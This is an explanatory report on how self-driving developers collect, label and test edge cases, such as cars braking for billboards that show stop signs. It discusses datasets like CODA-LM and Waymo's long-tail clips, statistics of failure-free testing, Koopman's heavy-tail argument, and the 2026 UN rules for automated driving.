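The researchers later extended CODA by 8,711 scenes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CODA-LM, which adds written descriptions to 9,768 scenes. OpenAI's GPT-4V drafted the descriptions, and people checked and revised them. A model being tested has to describe the whole scene, explain a marked object and suggest how to drive. GPT-4, working from text alone, then scores each answer against the reference. Scores are shown here on a scale up to 100.

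| Model | Whole scene | Marked object | Driving suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA1.5 13B | 24.5 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

The team trained its own model, CODA-VLM, on the other CODA-LM images. Its lead on marked objects shows that a few thousand examples can help a lot, although it also had the advantage of learning the style of the reference answers. GPT-4V may have had a similar advantage because it drafted those answers.

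These scores cannot replace the detection results. In the first task, the judge deducts points for anything the model mentions that is not in the reference, so a model would lose points for noticing a hazard that both GPT-4V and the human annotators had overlooked. In the second, a red rectangle already marks the object, so the model only has to explain it.

*RAC3* (2024) tests a method on CODA-LM, while *AppleVLM* (2026) uses it to fine-tune a driving model. Because CODA-LM is used for both testing and training, developers have to keep its 500 test images out of the training data, or a good score may only show that the model memorized them.

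### Clips from customers' cars

A fleet of cars encounters far more edge cases than researchers can film, but it can't upload all of its footage. Eight cameras that each take ten images a second produce 288,000 images an hour. Developers can program triggers, which are rules that make a car save and upload a short clip.

| Trigger | Case it could catch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects something on a list | An animal in the lane | Misses whatever the software misses |
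| Driver and software disagree | The software would stop at a burger logo, but the driver carries on | Misses errors that the driver also makes |
| The driver takes over | The driver accelerates when the car brakes for a billboard | Includes takeovers out of impatience |

Disagreement between the driver and the software is the most promising trigger for collecting look-alikes because nobody has to know in advance what to search for. In shadow mode, the software runs without controlling the car, so the developer can record when it would have stopped unnecessarily without making the car stop. The same comparison can reveal missed obstacles if the driver swerves where the software would have driven straight on.

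Takeovers provide similar evidence while the software is driving. For example, each time a Tesla driver pressed the accelerator to override unexpected braking, the car could have saved a clip. But people also take over because they are in a hurry or want a different lane, so someone still has to sort the clips. Drivers may also not intervene when the error is small, such as slight braking for the moon.

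Companies publish little about how well their triggers work. The most detailed public account of selecting clips from a fleet comes from Waymo, which searches drives it has already recorded.

### Waymo's long-tail dataset

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, from cars with eight cameras. The stated total is about 12 hours, although that many clips would last about 22. The clips come from both automated and manual drives.

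The team divided its recordings into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins, special vehicles and "foreign object debris". For most categories, a rule defines what to look for, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or a large box in the car's path. A program applies these rules to labels that Waymo's software generated for objects, maps, tracks and predicted movements. For the "Spotlight" category, the team also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular rare objects.

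In a trial on 6,391,012 miles (about 10.3 million km) of recordings, the program selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then kept about 30% of this selection, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 recorded.

This percentage depends as much on Waymo's rules as on how rare danger is. Stricter rules would make edge cases look rarer, and Xu and colleagues do not report how many the program missed. The program could not apply its rules to objects that the automatic labelling overlooked, so it may miss some of the worst perception failures. The Gemini searches may find some of these.

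The categories also show how hard edge cases are to sort. "Foreign object debris" includes floods and roadside fires as well as animals and broken glass. No category is specifically for false signs or pictures of people, though "Spotlight" or "Others" may include a few.

To compare datasets, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of each scene from 0 to 100. The top tenth of Waymo's clips averaged about 93, and Waymo's dataset scored higher than the others throughout. This supports the claim that the dataset contains unusual scenes, but the test is not fully independent because Gemini had also helped find some of them.

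### Labels for a good response

The developer of an end-to-end system needs to know how the car should respond to an object as well as where the object is. Waymo's raters first find the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. The raters see a small, varied selection, choose three and score each from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and deducting two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or poor progress.

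A driving model gets a high score if its own path is close to one that the raters liked:

score = rater's score × 0.1^max(error / tolerance − 1, 0)

The error is the distance between the model's path and a path scored by raters, measured both sideways and along the road. Each distance is divided by its tolerance, and the larger ratio counts. At 40 km/h or more, the sideways tolerance after three seconds is one metre. If the raters gave a path 8 points and the model's path is 1.2 metres to the side of it, the score is 8 × 0.1^(1.2 − 1), or about 5. The metric compares the model's path with three rated paths and keeps the best score, averaged over the positions after three and five seconds. The result can't fall below 4.

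This is better than comparing the model only with what the car did, because a driver may safely pass an obstacle on either side. But the penalty for needless braking is too small for a catalogue of look-alikes, where needless braking is the main danger. A path with needless braking and poor progress could still score 8 out of 10, unless the raters also considered it unsafe.

Training on the clips modestly raised the score of Waymo's simple test model, from 7.14 to 7.22 on an internal test set, and other improvements brought it to 7.39. Poutine, the best model that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, scored 7.99 on the public test. Other researchers have begun to add to the labels. *HERMES* (2026), for example, builds its own long-tail annotations on the same clips.

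### Driving by what the network sees

Researchers can provoke failures instead of waiting for them. For *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) built a simulator with two seats, each with a steering wheel and pedals. One person drives the virtual car but sees only the output of a segmentation network, a picture in which each class of object has its own colour. A second person sees the normal scene and takes over if the situation becomes dangerous. For example, if the network's output doesn't show a pedestrian, the first driver may head straight for them.

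Edge cases can be collected by saving the three seconds before each takeover by a human driver. In one study, the drivers then recorded the reason for the takeover, with "boredom" as one of the options. To produce failures quickly, the researchers deliberately trained the network for only a short time, and the second driver had to intervene every 3.34 km on average.

The researchers selected 50 cases involving pedestrians, which gave them 1,500 images. They substituted these for 1,500 ordinary training images and fully trained a new network. For comparison, they trained another network on ordinary scenes with about as many pedestrian pixels. The table shows how well the predicted pedestrian areas overlapped with the real ones, averaged over five training runs.

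| Training images | Dangerous test scenes | Ordinary test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 46.0% | 49.4% |
| More pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| Edge cases from takeovers | 56.8% | 53.8% |

The edge cases helped most in dangerous scenes, but adding pedestrians accounted for 8.0 of the 10.8 points of improvement. Kowol and colleagues write that adding pedestrians had no positive effect and that the edge cases brought a gain of 2.19%. Both statements match the average over all classes, but not the results for pedestrians. On ordinary scenes, the network trained on edge cases did slightly worse than the one trained on extra pedestrians.

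In a second round, two drivers tested all three networks without knowing which one they were using. They averaged 13.8 km between takeovers with the edge-case network and 7.5 to 7.7 km with the other two. This is encouraging, but each network caused only 11 to 21 takeovers, so chance could explain the difference.

The method is better at finding missed objects than false detections. At first, the person driving by the network's output sometimes braked suddenly for small patches that wrongly indicated a vehicle or pedestrian, but with practice the drivers learned to ignore them. A catalogue based on these takeovers would therefore leave out many of the network's false alarms, even though a car's software might still react to them. The tests also used only two drivers and good simulated weather.

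### Sorting, duplicates and retraining

A catalogue can grow quickly without becoming more varied. The 1,500 images in *A-Eye* come from only 50 events, with 30 nearly identical images of each. A fleet can produce even more repetition if hundreds of cars send clips of the same billboard.

A developer can find duplicates by comparing the clips' locations and the features that a network computes from their images. It makes sense to keep several versions of a case, such as the billboard by day, at night and from another lane, and to record how often cars reported it before deleting the other reports, because that count is the only evidence of how common the case is. All clips of one event also need to stay together in either the training or the test data, like the copied signs in TS-1M.

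Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-C4L*, describe a way to sort a catalogue and use it for further training. They gave CLIP descriptions of difficult conditions and had it search CODA for matching images. It found 1,202 with glare and 2,509 with fog, and the researchers checked the selection by hand. The fog images make up about a quarter of the collection, which is surprisingly high, so some may show only haze or an overcast sky.

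CLIP also gave each image a confidence score for how well it matched the description. The researchers spread clear and doubtful examples evenly over the training, validation and test sets, so that no set contained only easy ones. They then added copies of the images with changes such as blur or different brightness.

Training only on the new cases can make a network forget what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hu and colleagues therefore mixed in 10,000 ordinary images from Waymo's older public dataset. After each round, they add the new cases that the network still finds uncertain to this core set. They measure uncertainty by showing the network several altered copies of an image:

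uncertainty = 1 − (copies with the most common answer / all copies)

If the network gives the same answer for seven out of ten copies of an image, the uncertainty is 0.3. If it gives the same answer for only five copies of another image, the uncertainty is 0.5. The researchers set the threshold at 0.4, so only the second image joins the core set and is used again in later training.

The table gives average precision before and after this training for two detectors.

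| Test images | Sparse R-CNN | Cascade-DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | 14.6% → 32.5% | 18.8% → 30.4% |
| Fog | 16.7% → 30.7% | 18.0% → 24.9% |
| Ordinary Waymo images | 36.4% → 34.7% | 35.5% → 33.3% |

Both detectors improved greatly in glare and fog but became slightly worse on ordinary images. The size of the core set affects this balance. With 20,000 ordinary images in the set, their performance on ordinary images dropped less, but they also improved less in glare and fog.

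The altered copies seem to have helped more than sorting by confidence. With a random split and no altered copies, Sparse R-CNN reached 20.4% in glare. Sorting raised this to 23.9%, and adding altered copies to the random split raised it to 29.7%. These comparisons are approximate because changing the split also changes the test images.

Glare and fog affect the whole image, so the experiment does not show that the method would work for unknown objects or look-alikes, each of which may appear in only a few images.

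### What the catalogues leave out

Most published catalogues contain real hazards in or near the car's path. CODA's risk criterion excludes roadside restaurant logos, even if they make a car brake hard, as well as most billboards and the petrol station flags that a Tesla displayed as traffic lights. Anomaly segmentation benchmarks also concentrate on unfamiliar objects. A system could therefore do well on all of these tests and still stop for a restaurant logo.

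CODA scores detectors by average recall, which rewards correct detections but does not penalize false ones, so adding logos to it would not be enough to test whether a system mistakes them for signs. A useful catalogue of look-alikes would need images in which the correct result is no sign, and a score that falls when the system reports one.

Where and when cars drive also limits the collections. KITTI comes from a single mid-size German city, and most of the clips in Waymo's long-tail dataset come from three cities that the company does not name. In CODA's first release, 75% of the scenes had clear weather, 4% had rain and 9% were at night. A fleet that never drives in rural Australia will not record kangaroos, and a robotaxi company that suspends service in floods for safety will collect few clips of flooded roads.

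The search software also biases the catalogue, though less obviously. If a detector is confident that a logo is a stop sign, a search for unfamiliar objects will miss it. Reviewers can remove clips selected by mistake but cannot recover those the software missed. Checking a random sample of the rejected recordings would help find them, as would comparing the car's actions with the driver's.

Outsiders can check little of this, because the largest catalogues are private. Waymo's public clips are a small selection from millions of miles of driving, and Qualcomm has not released the recordings behind its sign-recognition results. Even CODA's program relied on a detector trained on private data. Companies have reasons to keep such material private, including its cost and the privacy of people in the images. But when they don't share it, one company can fix an error with a particular billboard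 while another company's cars still brake for it.

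## When has a system been tested on enough edge cases?

A system has been tested on enough edge cases when its developer has evidence that the car reliably handles the cases in the developer's catalogue, and that the cases nobody has found yet add only a small risk. No fixed number of cases is enough to show this. Tests can directly show how the car handles catalogued cases, but estimating the risk from undiscovered ones depends on statistics whose assumptions often don't hold for driving.

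### From a recording to a pass criterion

Andy Weedman's Tesla stopped for a stop sign printed on a billboard. A developer with a recording of a car braking for that billboard could turn it into a test. The test entry should contain the camera images, the car's speed and position, the map, and a label that marks the sign as part of an advertisement.

The cheapest test is to replay the recording. Engineers run new software on the old images and check whether it still reports a stop sign that applies to the road. The images are real, but they don't change with the new software's decisions. Once the new software would have driven differently from the recorded car, it is processing images taken from the wrong place. For example, if the recorded car braked at 3 m/s² and the new software would have continued at 56 km/h, the two cars would be 6 metres apart after two seconds and 24 metres apart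 after four.

Engineers can avoid this by rebuilding the scene in simulation, where the images change with the car's actions. One technique turns the recording into a cloud of small coloured blobs, called 3D Gaussian splats, which a program can draw from new viewpoints. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) points out that such reconstructions break down visually if the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured everything visible from the new route.

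In a simulation, the engineers can also vary the scene. Combining six distances from the road, five sizes of sign, four kinds of light and three speeds, each with and without a car close behind, gives 720 runs. They can also insert the billboard into recordings of other roads, but its lighting, blur and perspective must match the recording, or the detector may react to traces of the editing.

Finally, the test needs a pass criterion. The developer could run each version twice, once with the advertisement and once with a blank billboard, and fail the car if the advertisement makes it slow down by more than an extra 5 km/h. A car that ignored every stop sign would also pass, so each version needs another run with a real stop sign in front of the billboard, in which the car must stop at the line.

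### Why image tests and whole-car tests can disagree

Suppose two detectors each process 100 frames of an approach to the billboard, and the car brakes only after five detections in a row.

| Detector | Frames with a false sign | Longest unbroken series | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 frames | No |
| B | 10 | 10 frames | Yes |

B would rank first in a test on single images because it makes half as many errors, but only B's errors make the car brake. Spatial memory can have a similar effect, since one stable detection may be enough for the car to store the sign.

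The labels can also make a detector's test score disagree with how the car behaves. If labellers marked every visible stop sign, including one pictured on a billboard, a detector that reports the pictured sign is scored as correct even though the car stops where it shouldn't.

A whole-car test has the opposite weakness, because a car can pass for the wrong reason. A lorry may have hidden the billboard, or the car may have used its map instead of the output of a detector that was wrong throughout. The same car could fail where the map is outdated. Developers therefore need image tests to find the faulty component and whole-car tests to measure the consequences.

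### Scenes from a world model

A world model is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record next, given the scene so far and the car's actions. Waymo introduced a world model in February 2026 based on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

Engineers can control the model by changing the car's actions, the scene's layout (including traffic lights and other road users) or a written description. They can also start with a real event and generate what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulated sensor data, which it describes as the most realistic option because the scenes come from real footage.

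Engineers could change the billboard scene from noon to night or describe a new advertisement in words. Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, but no logo or advertisement that resembles a sign.

Waymo calls the results high-fidelity but gives no measurement in its announcement. Looking realistic to people is not enough, because a detector may react to details that people overlook. A better check would run the same driving software on real events and on generated copies of them, and count how often its decisions match. This check is especially important for altered signs, because a world model could easily smooth away the pattern that makes the attack work.

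One of Waymo's February examples was a flooded residential street with furniture floating in it. In April, a Waymo detected water on a road in San Antonio and drove on. The accident shows why a realistic scene is of little use without the right pass criterion. It is not evidence that the simulations were poor, because Waymo doesn't say whether it had used generated floods to test that decision.

A more basic limit is that simulation "only tests things you have thought of", as Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, put it in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). A world model reduces this problem slightly because it can add details that nobody requested, but engineers still choose which scenes to generate and what counts as a failure.

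### What a series without failures proves

Suppose a car passes a test N times without a failure, and each run is independent with the same failure probability p. The probability of such a perfect result is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N for large N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

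| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a system has no failures in N independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N. To show that a car stops for fewer than 1 in 10,000 look-alikes, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 independent runs with no false stop, or about 47,000 with one.

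The 720 billboard runs all use the same advertisement, so their apparent limit of about 0.4% may not hold for other billboards. Suppose the engineers instead used ten different billboards with 72 runs each, and the car's reaction depended only on the billboard's design. They would have only ten independent trials, and the limit would be 26%. Testing the same billboards in more weather conditions and from more camera angles would not lower it. The engineers also chose which versions to test, so the failure rate in the test may not match the rate on the road, where some versions are far more common than others.

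The same calculation applies to distance. Koopman considers a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles and suggests testing for three to ten times that distance. The lower figure matches the 3/N rule, because 300 million miles without a critical mishap would give an upper limit of one per 100 million miles. In February 2026, Waymo reported nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Even with no critical mishaps, that distance would only show a rate below about one per 67 million miles.

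The assumption that p stays the same also fails in driving. Each software update can change p, as can a move to a city with snow or different signs. A developer can still use results from older software, but has to argue that the update did not affect the behaviour in question. The failure count also includes only failures that somebody noticed.

### How much is still unseen?

The 3/N rule doesn't show how many kinds of edge case are missing from the tests. For that, developers can use the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing:

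chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all encounters

If 120 of 1,000 recorded encounters are of types that appeared only once, about 12% of further encounters will be of types not yet seen. If one of the 1,000 were removed at random, there would be a 12% chance that its type appeared nowhere among the other 999. The next real encounter is about as likely to be of a type not among the 1,000.

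*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives the more general version, which also covers types that have appeared once, twice or more. If 60 types appeared exactly twice, the chance that the next encounter is of a type seen once is about 2 × 60 / 1,000, or another 12%. Together, about 24% of further encounters would be of types the developer has seen once or never. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to any minimum number of examples, though its analyses concern edge sensing rather than driving.

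The estimate assumes that the recorded encounters are a random sample of future ones. Most catalogues are far from random, because search programs and triggers select the clips. Future encounters also differ from past ones when a fleet enters a new city or a restaurant chain starts a new advertising campaign. Encounters are not independent when they involve the same object, such as a billboard that twenty cars pass.

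The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide encounters into types. Suppose 40 of the 120 one-off encounters are logos of different restaurant chains. If engineers count them all as "restaurant logo", they are no longer one-offs, and the estimate falls from 12% to 8% although the car has seen nothing new. Deleting duplicates inflates the estimate, because every remaining entry then looks like a one-off.

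Even a correct estimate of how often new types of edge cases appear doesn't measure how dangerous they are. For example, a hundred new logos may cause less harm than one new kind of barrier.

### Koopman's heavy tail

In 2018, Koopman argued that fixing each surprise after it happens may never make a car safe enough. He compared two hypothetical situations. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers drive a billion miles and fix everything they find. The last row of the table shows the Good-Turing estimate for his numbers.

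| | Few types | Many rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with each type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types found in a billion miles | Almost all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
| Share of further surprises that are new | Almost 0% | About 99% |

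If there are many rare types of edge case, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes improve the car by only about 1%. This pattern is called a heavy tail. Each type of event is very unlikely, but there are so many types that their combined risk stays large. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that this could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by repeatedly driving the car and fixing each failure.

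Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and he put a question mark after the claim that the real world has such a tail. A company could test the claim by measuring what share of the surprises in its driving logs belong to types seen only once. If that share stayed high after hundreds of millions of miles, it would support the claim.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a power law fits both ordinary driving and rare, dangerous deviations much better than models based on a bell curve. On a bell curve, a deviation of more than three standard deviations occurs about once in 370 cases, and one of more than six about once in 500 million. Under a power law, for example, a deviation twice as large might be only eight times rarer. This is indirect evidence that edge cases have a heavy tail, since the study covers how vehicles move,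 not the variety of objects and signs they encounter.

Koopman's more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* adds that ordinary things can combine in new ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then continue when the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it. Koopman also asks what a car would do about a student with a stop sign on a T-shirt. A catalogue with one entry for each kind of object would miss such cases.

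Retraining may also fail to fix a known error. Koopman cites the attempts to teach Waymo's cars to stop for school buses and speculates that end-to-end training makes bad behaviour harder to remove. If he is right, even his calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that every fix works.

Developers mostly respond with results from the road. Waymo cites its mileage, says its cars are improving road safety, and has claimed far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This evidence matters because a crash rate includes the effects of every surprise the fleet has met, even those nobody has catalogued, so it would rise if rare surprises caused many crashes. A car could also meet a surprise every million miles and still be safer than a human driver if few of those surprises led to harm.

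*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's approach to deployment. It treats readiness as a judgement about the remaining risk, which does not require a complete list of edge cases. In *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Mobileye describes using generative AI to find rare failures and turn them into targeted training.

Koopman now also thinks the right question is how much risk remains, but he thinks an acceptable level is easily a decade away, if developers can reach it at all. He notes that robotaxis already rely on remote assistants for situations the software can't handle. The crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote assistants. The car has to request this help, and it has no basis for doing so when its software classifies a logo as a stop sign with high confidence.

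An average can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another, which Koopman and Widen (2024) call risk transfer in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Suppose human drivers cause the deaths of 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians, while automated cars on the same roads cause the deaths of 20 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrian deaths rise by half.

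The crash data is good evidence about common harms in the cities where the cars already drive, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters and new places, where a heavy tail would matter most. Koopman's argument refutes the idea that a car is safe once it stops meeting new surprises in testing, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is too high.

### Standards for developers

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. For example, the camera may work perfectly while the software classifies a logo as a stop sign. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas.

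| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean stop sign in daylight | A billboard that has made the car brake |
| Unknown | An untested logo that the car would ignore | An untested logo that would make the car stop |

The developer aims to shrink the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing catalogue entries and fixing the failures reduces the known area by making hazardous scenarios safe. Road tests and varied simulations help find unknown hazards. The standard sets no universal mileage or fixed list of scenes, so the developer has to define and justify its own targets. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, which probably leaves most deliberately altered signs to other standards.

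UL 4600, a US standard that Koopman helped to write, centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. For the billboard, the claim might be that pictured signs do not cause dangerous braking. The evidence could include the simulated runs, a comparison of those runs with real drives, and records from cars in service. An assessor could object that all 720 runs used the same advertisement. In an older notice about a possible safety framework, NHTSA grouped both standards under "process measures", which concern how a developer manages risk.

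### Government rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The rules have two versions because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 applies under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 applies under a 1998 agreement that includes the US, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition of approvals.

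A forum official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the date about one month after adoption. January 2027 is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text at the end of July and they can still object.

Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, submit a safety case and monitor their cars after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, so a manufacturer that relied on a world model would have to show that the model's results can be trusted. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods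 with pass or fail limits, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The law firm Sidley makes the same point in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply this benchmark, as long as they explain their method. This flexibility suits different designs, but it could also lead two companies to test very different sets of edge cases.

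Monitoring vehicles after sale could reveal errors that cause no crash. European Commission research tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance between vehicles distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a measure might flag a car that brakes for a billboard while a lorry follows close behind.

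The US voted for the global regulation, but its vote does not make the regulation US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of such a regulation, and can decline if it gives a reason. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on testing and work zones, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. China is going further by drafting mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

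The European Union's approval rule for fully automated vehicles combines performance tests with the manufacturer's documentation that the system poses no unreasonable risk in "the relevant scenarios".

None of these official notices and summaries mentions a compulsory test with look-alike images or altered signs, but they are too brief to rule one out in the technical annexes. Even without such a test, a car that regularly stopped for billboards would fall short of the human benchmark, because a competent driver does not stop for a sign in an advertisement. An approval authority might notice this failure only if the manufacturer included a billboard in its tests. Altered signs might also fall under UN Regulation No. 155, which covers cybersecurity.

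The new global rules do not cover driver assistance systems, so they would not have applied to the Teslas that slowed for a restaurant logo or stopped for a billboard. A separate UN regulation covers those systems and holds the driver responsible for controlling the car, according to EUR-Lex.
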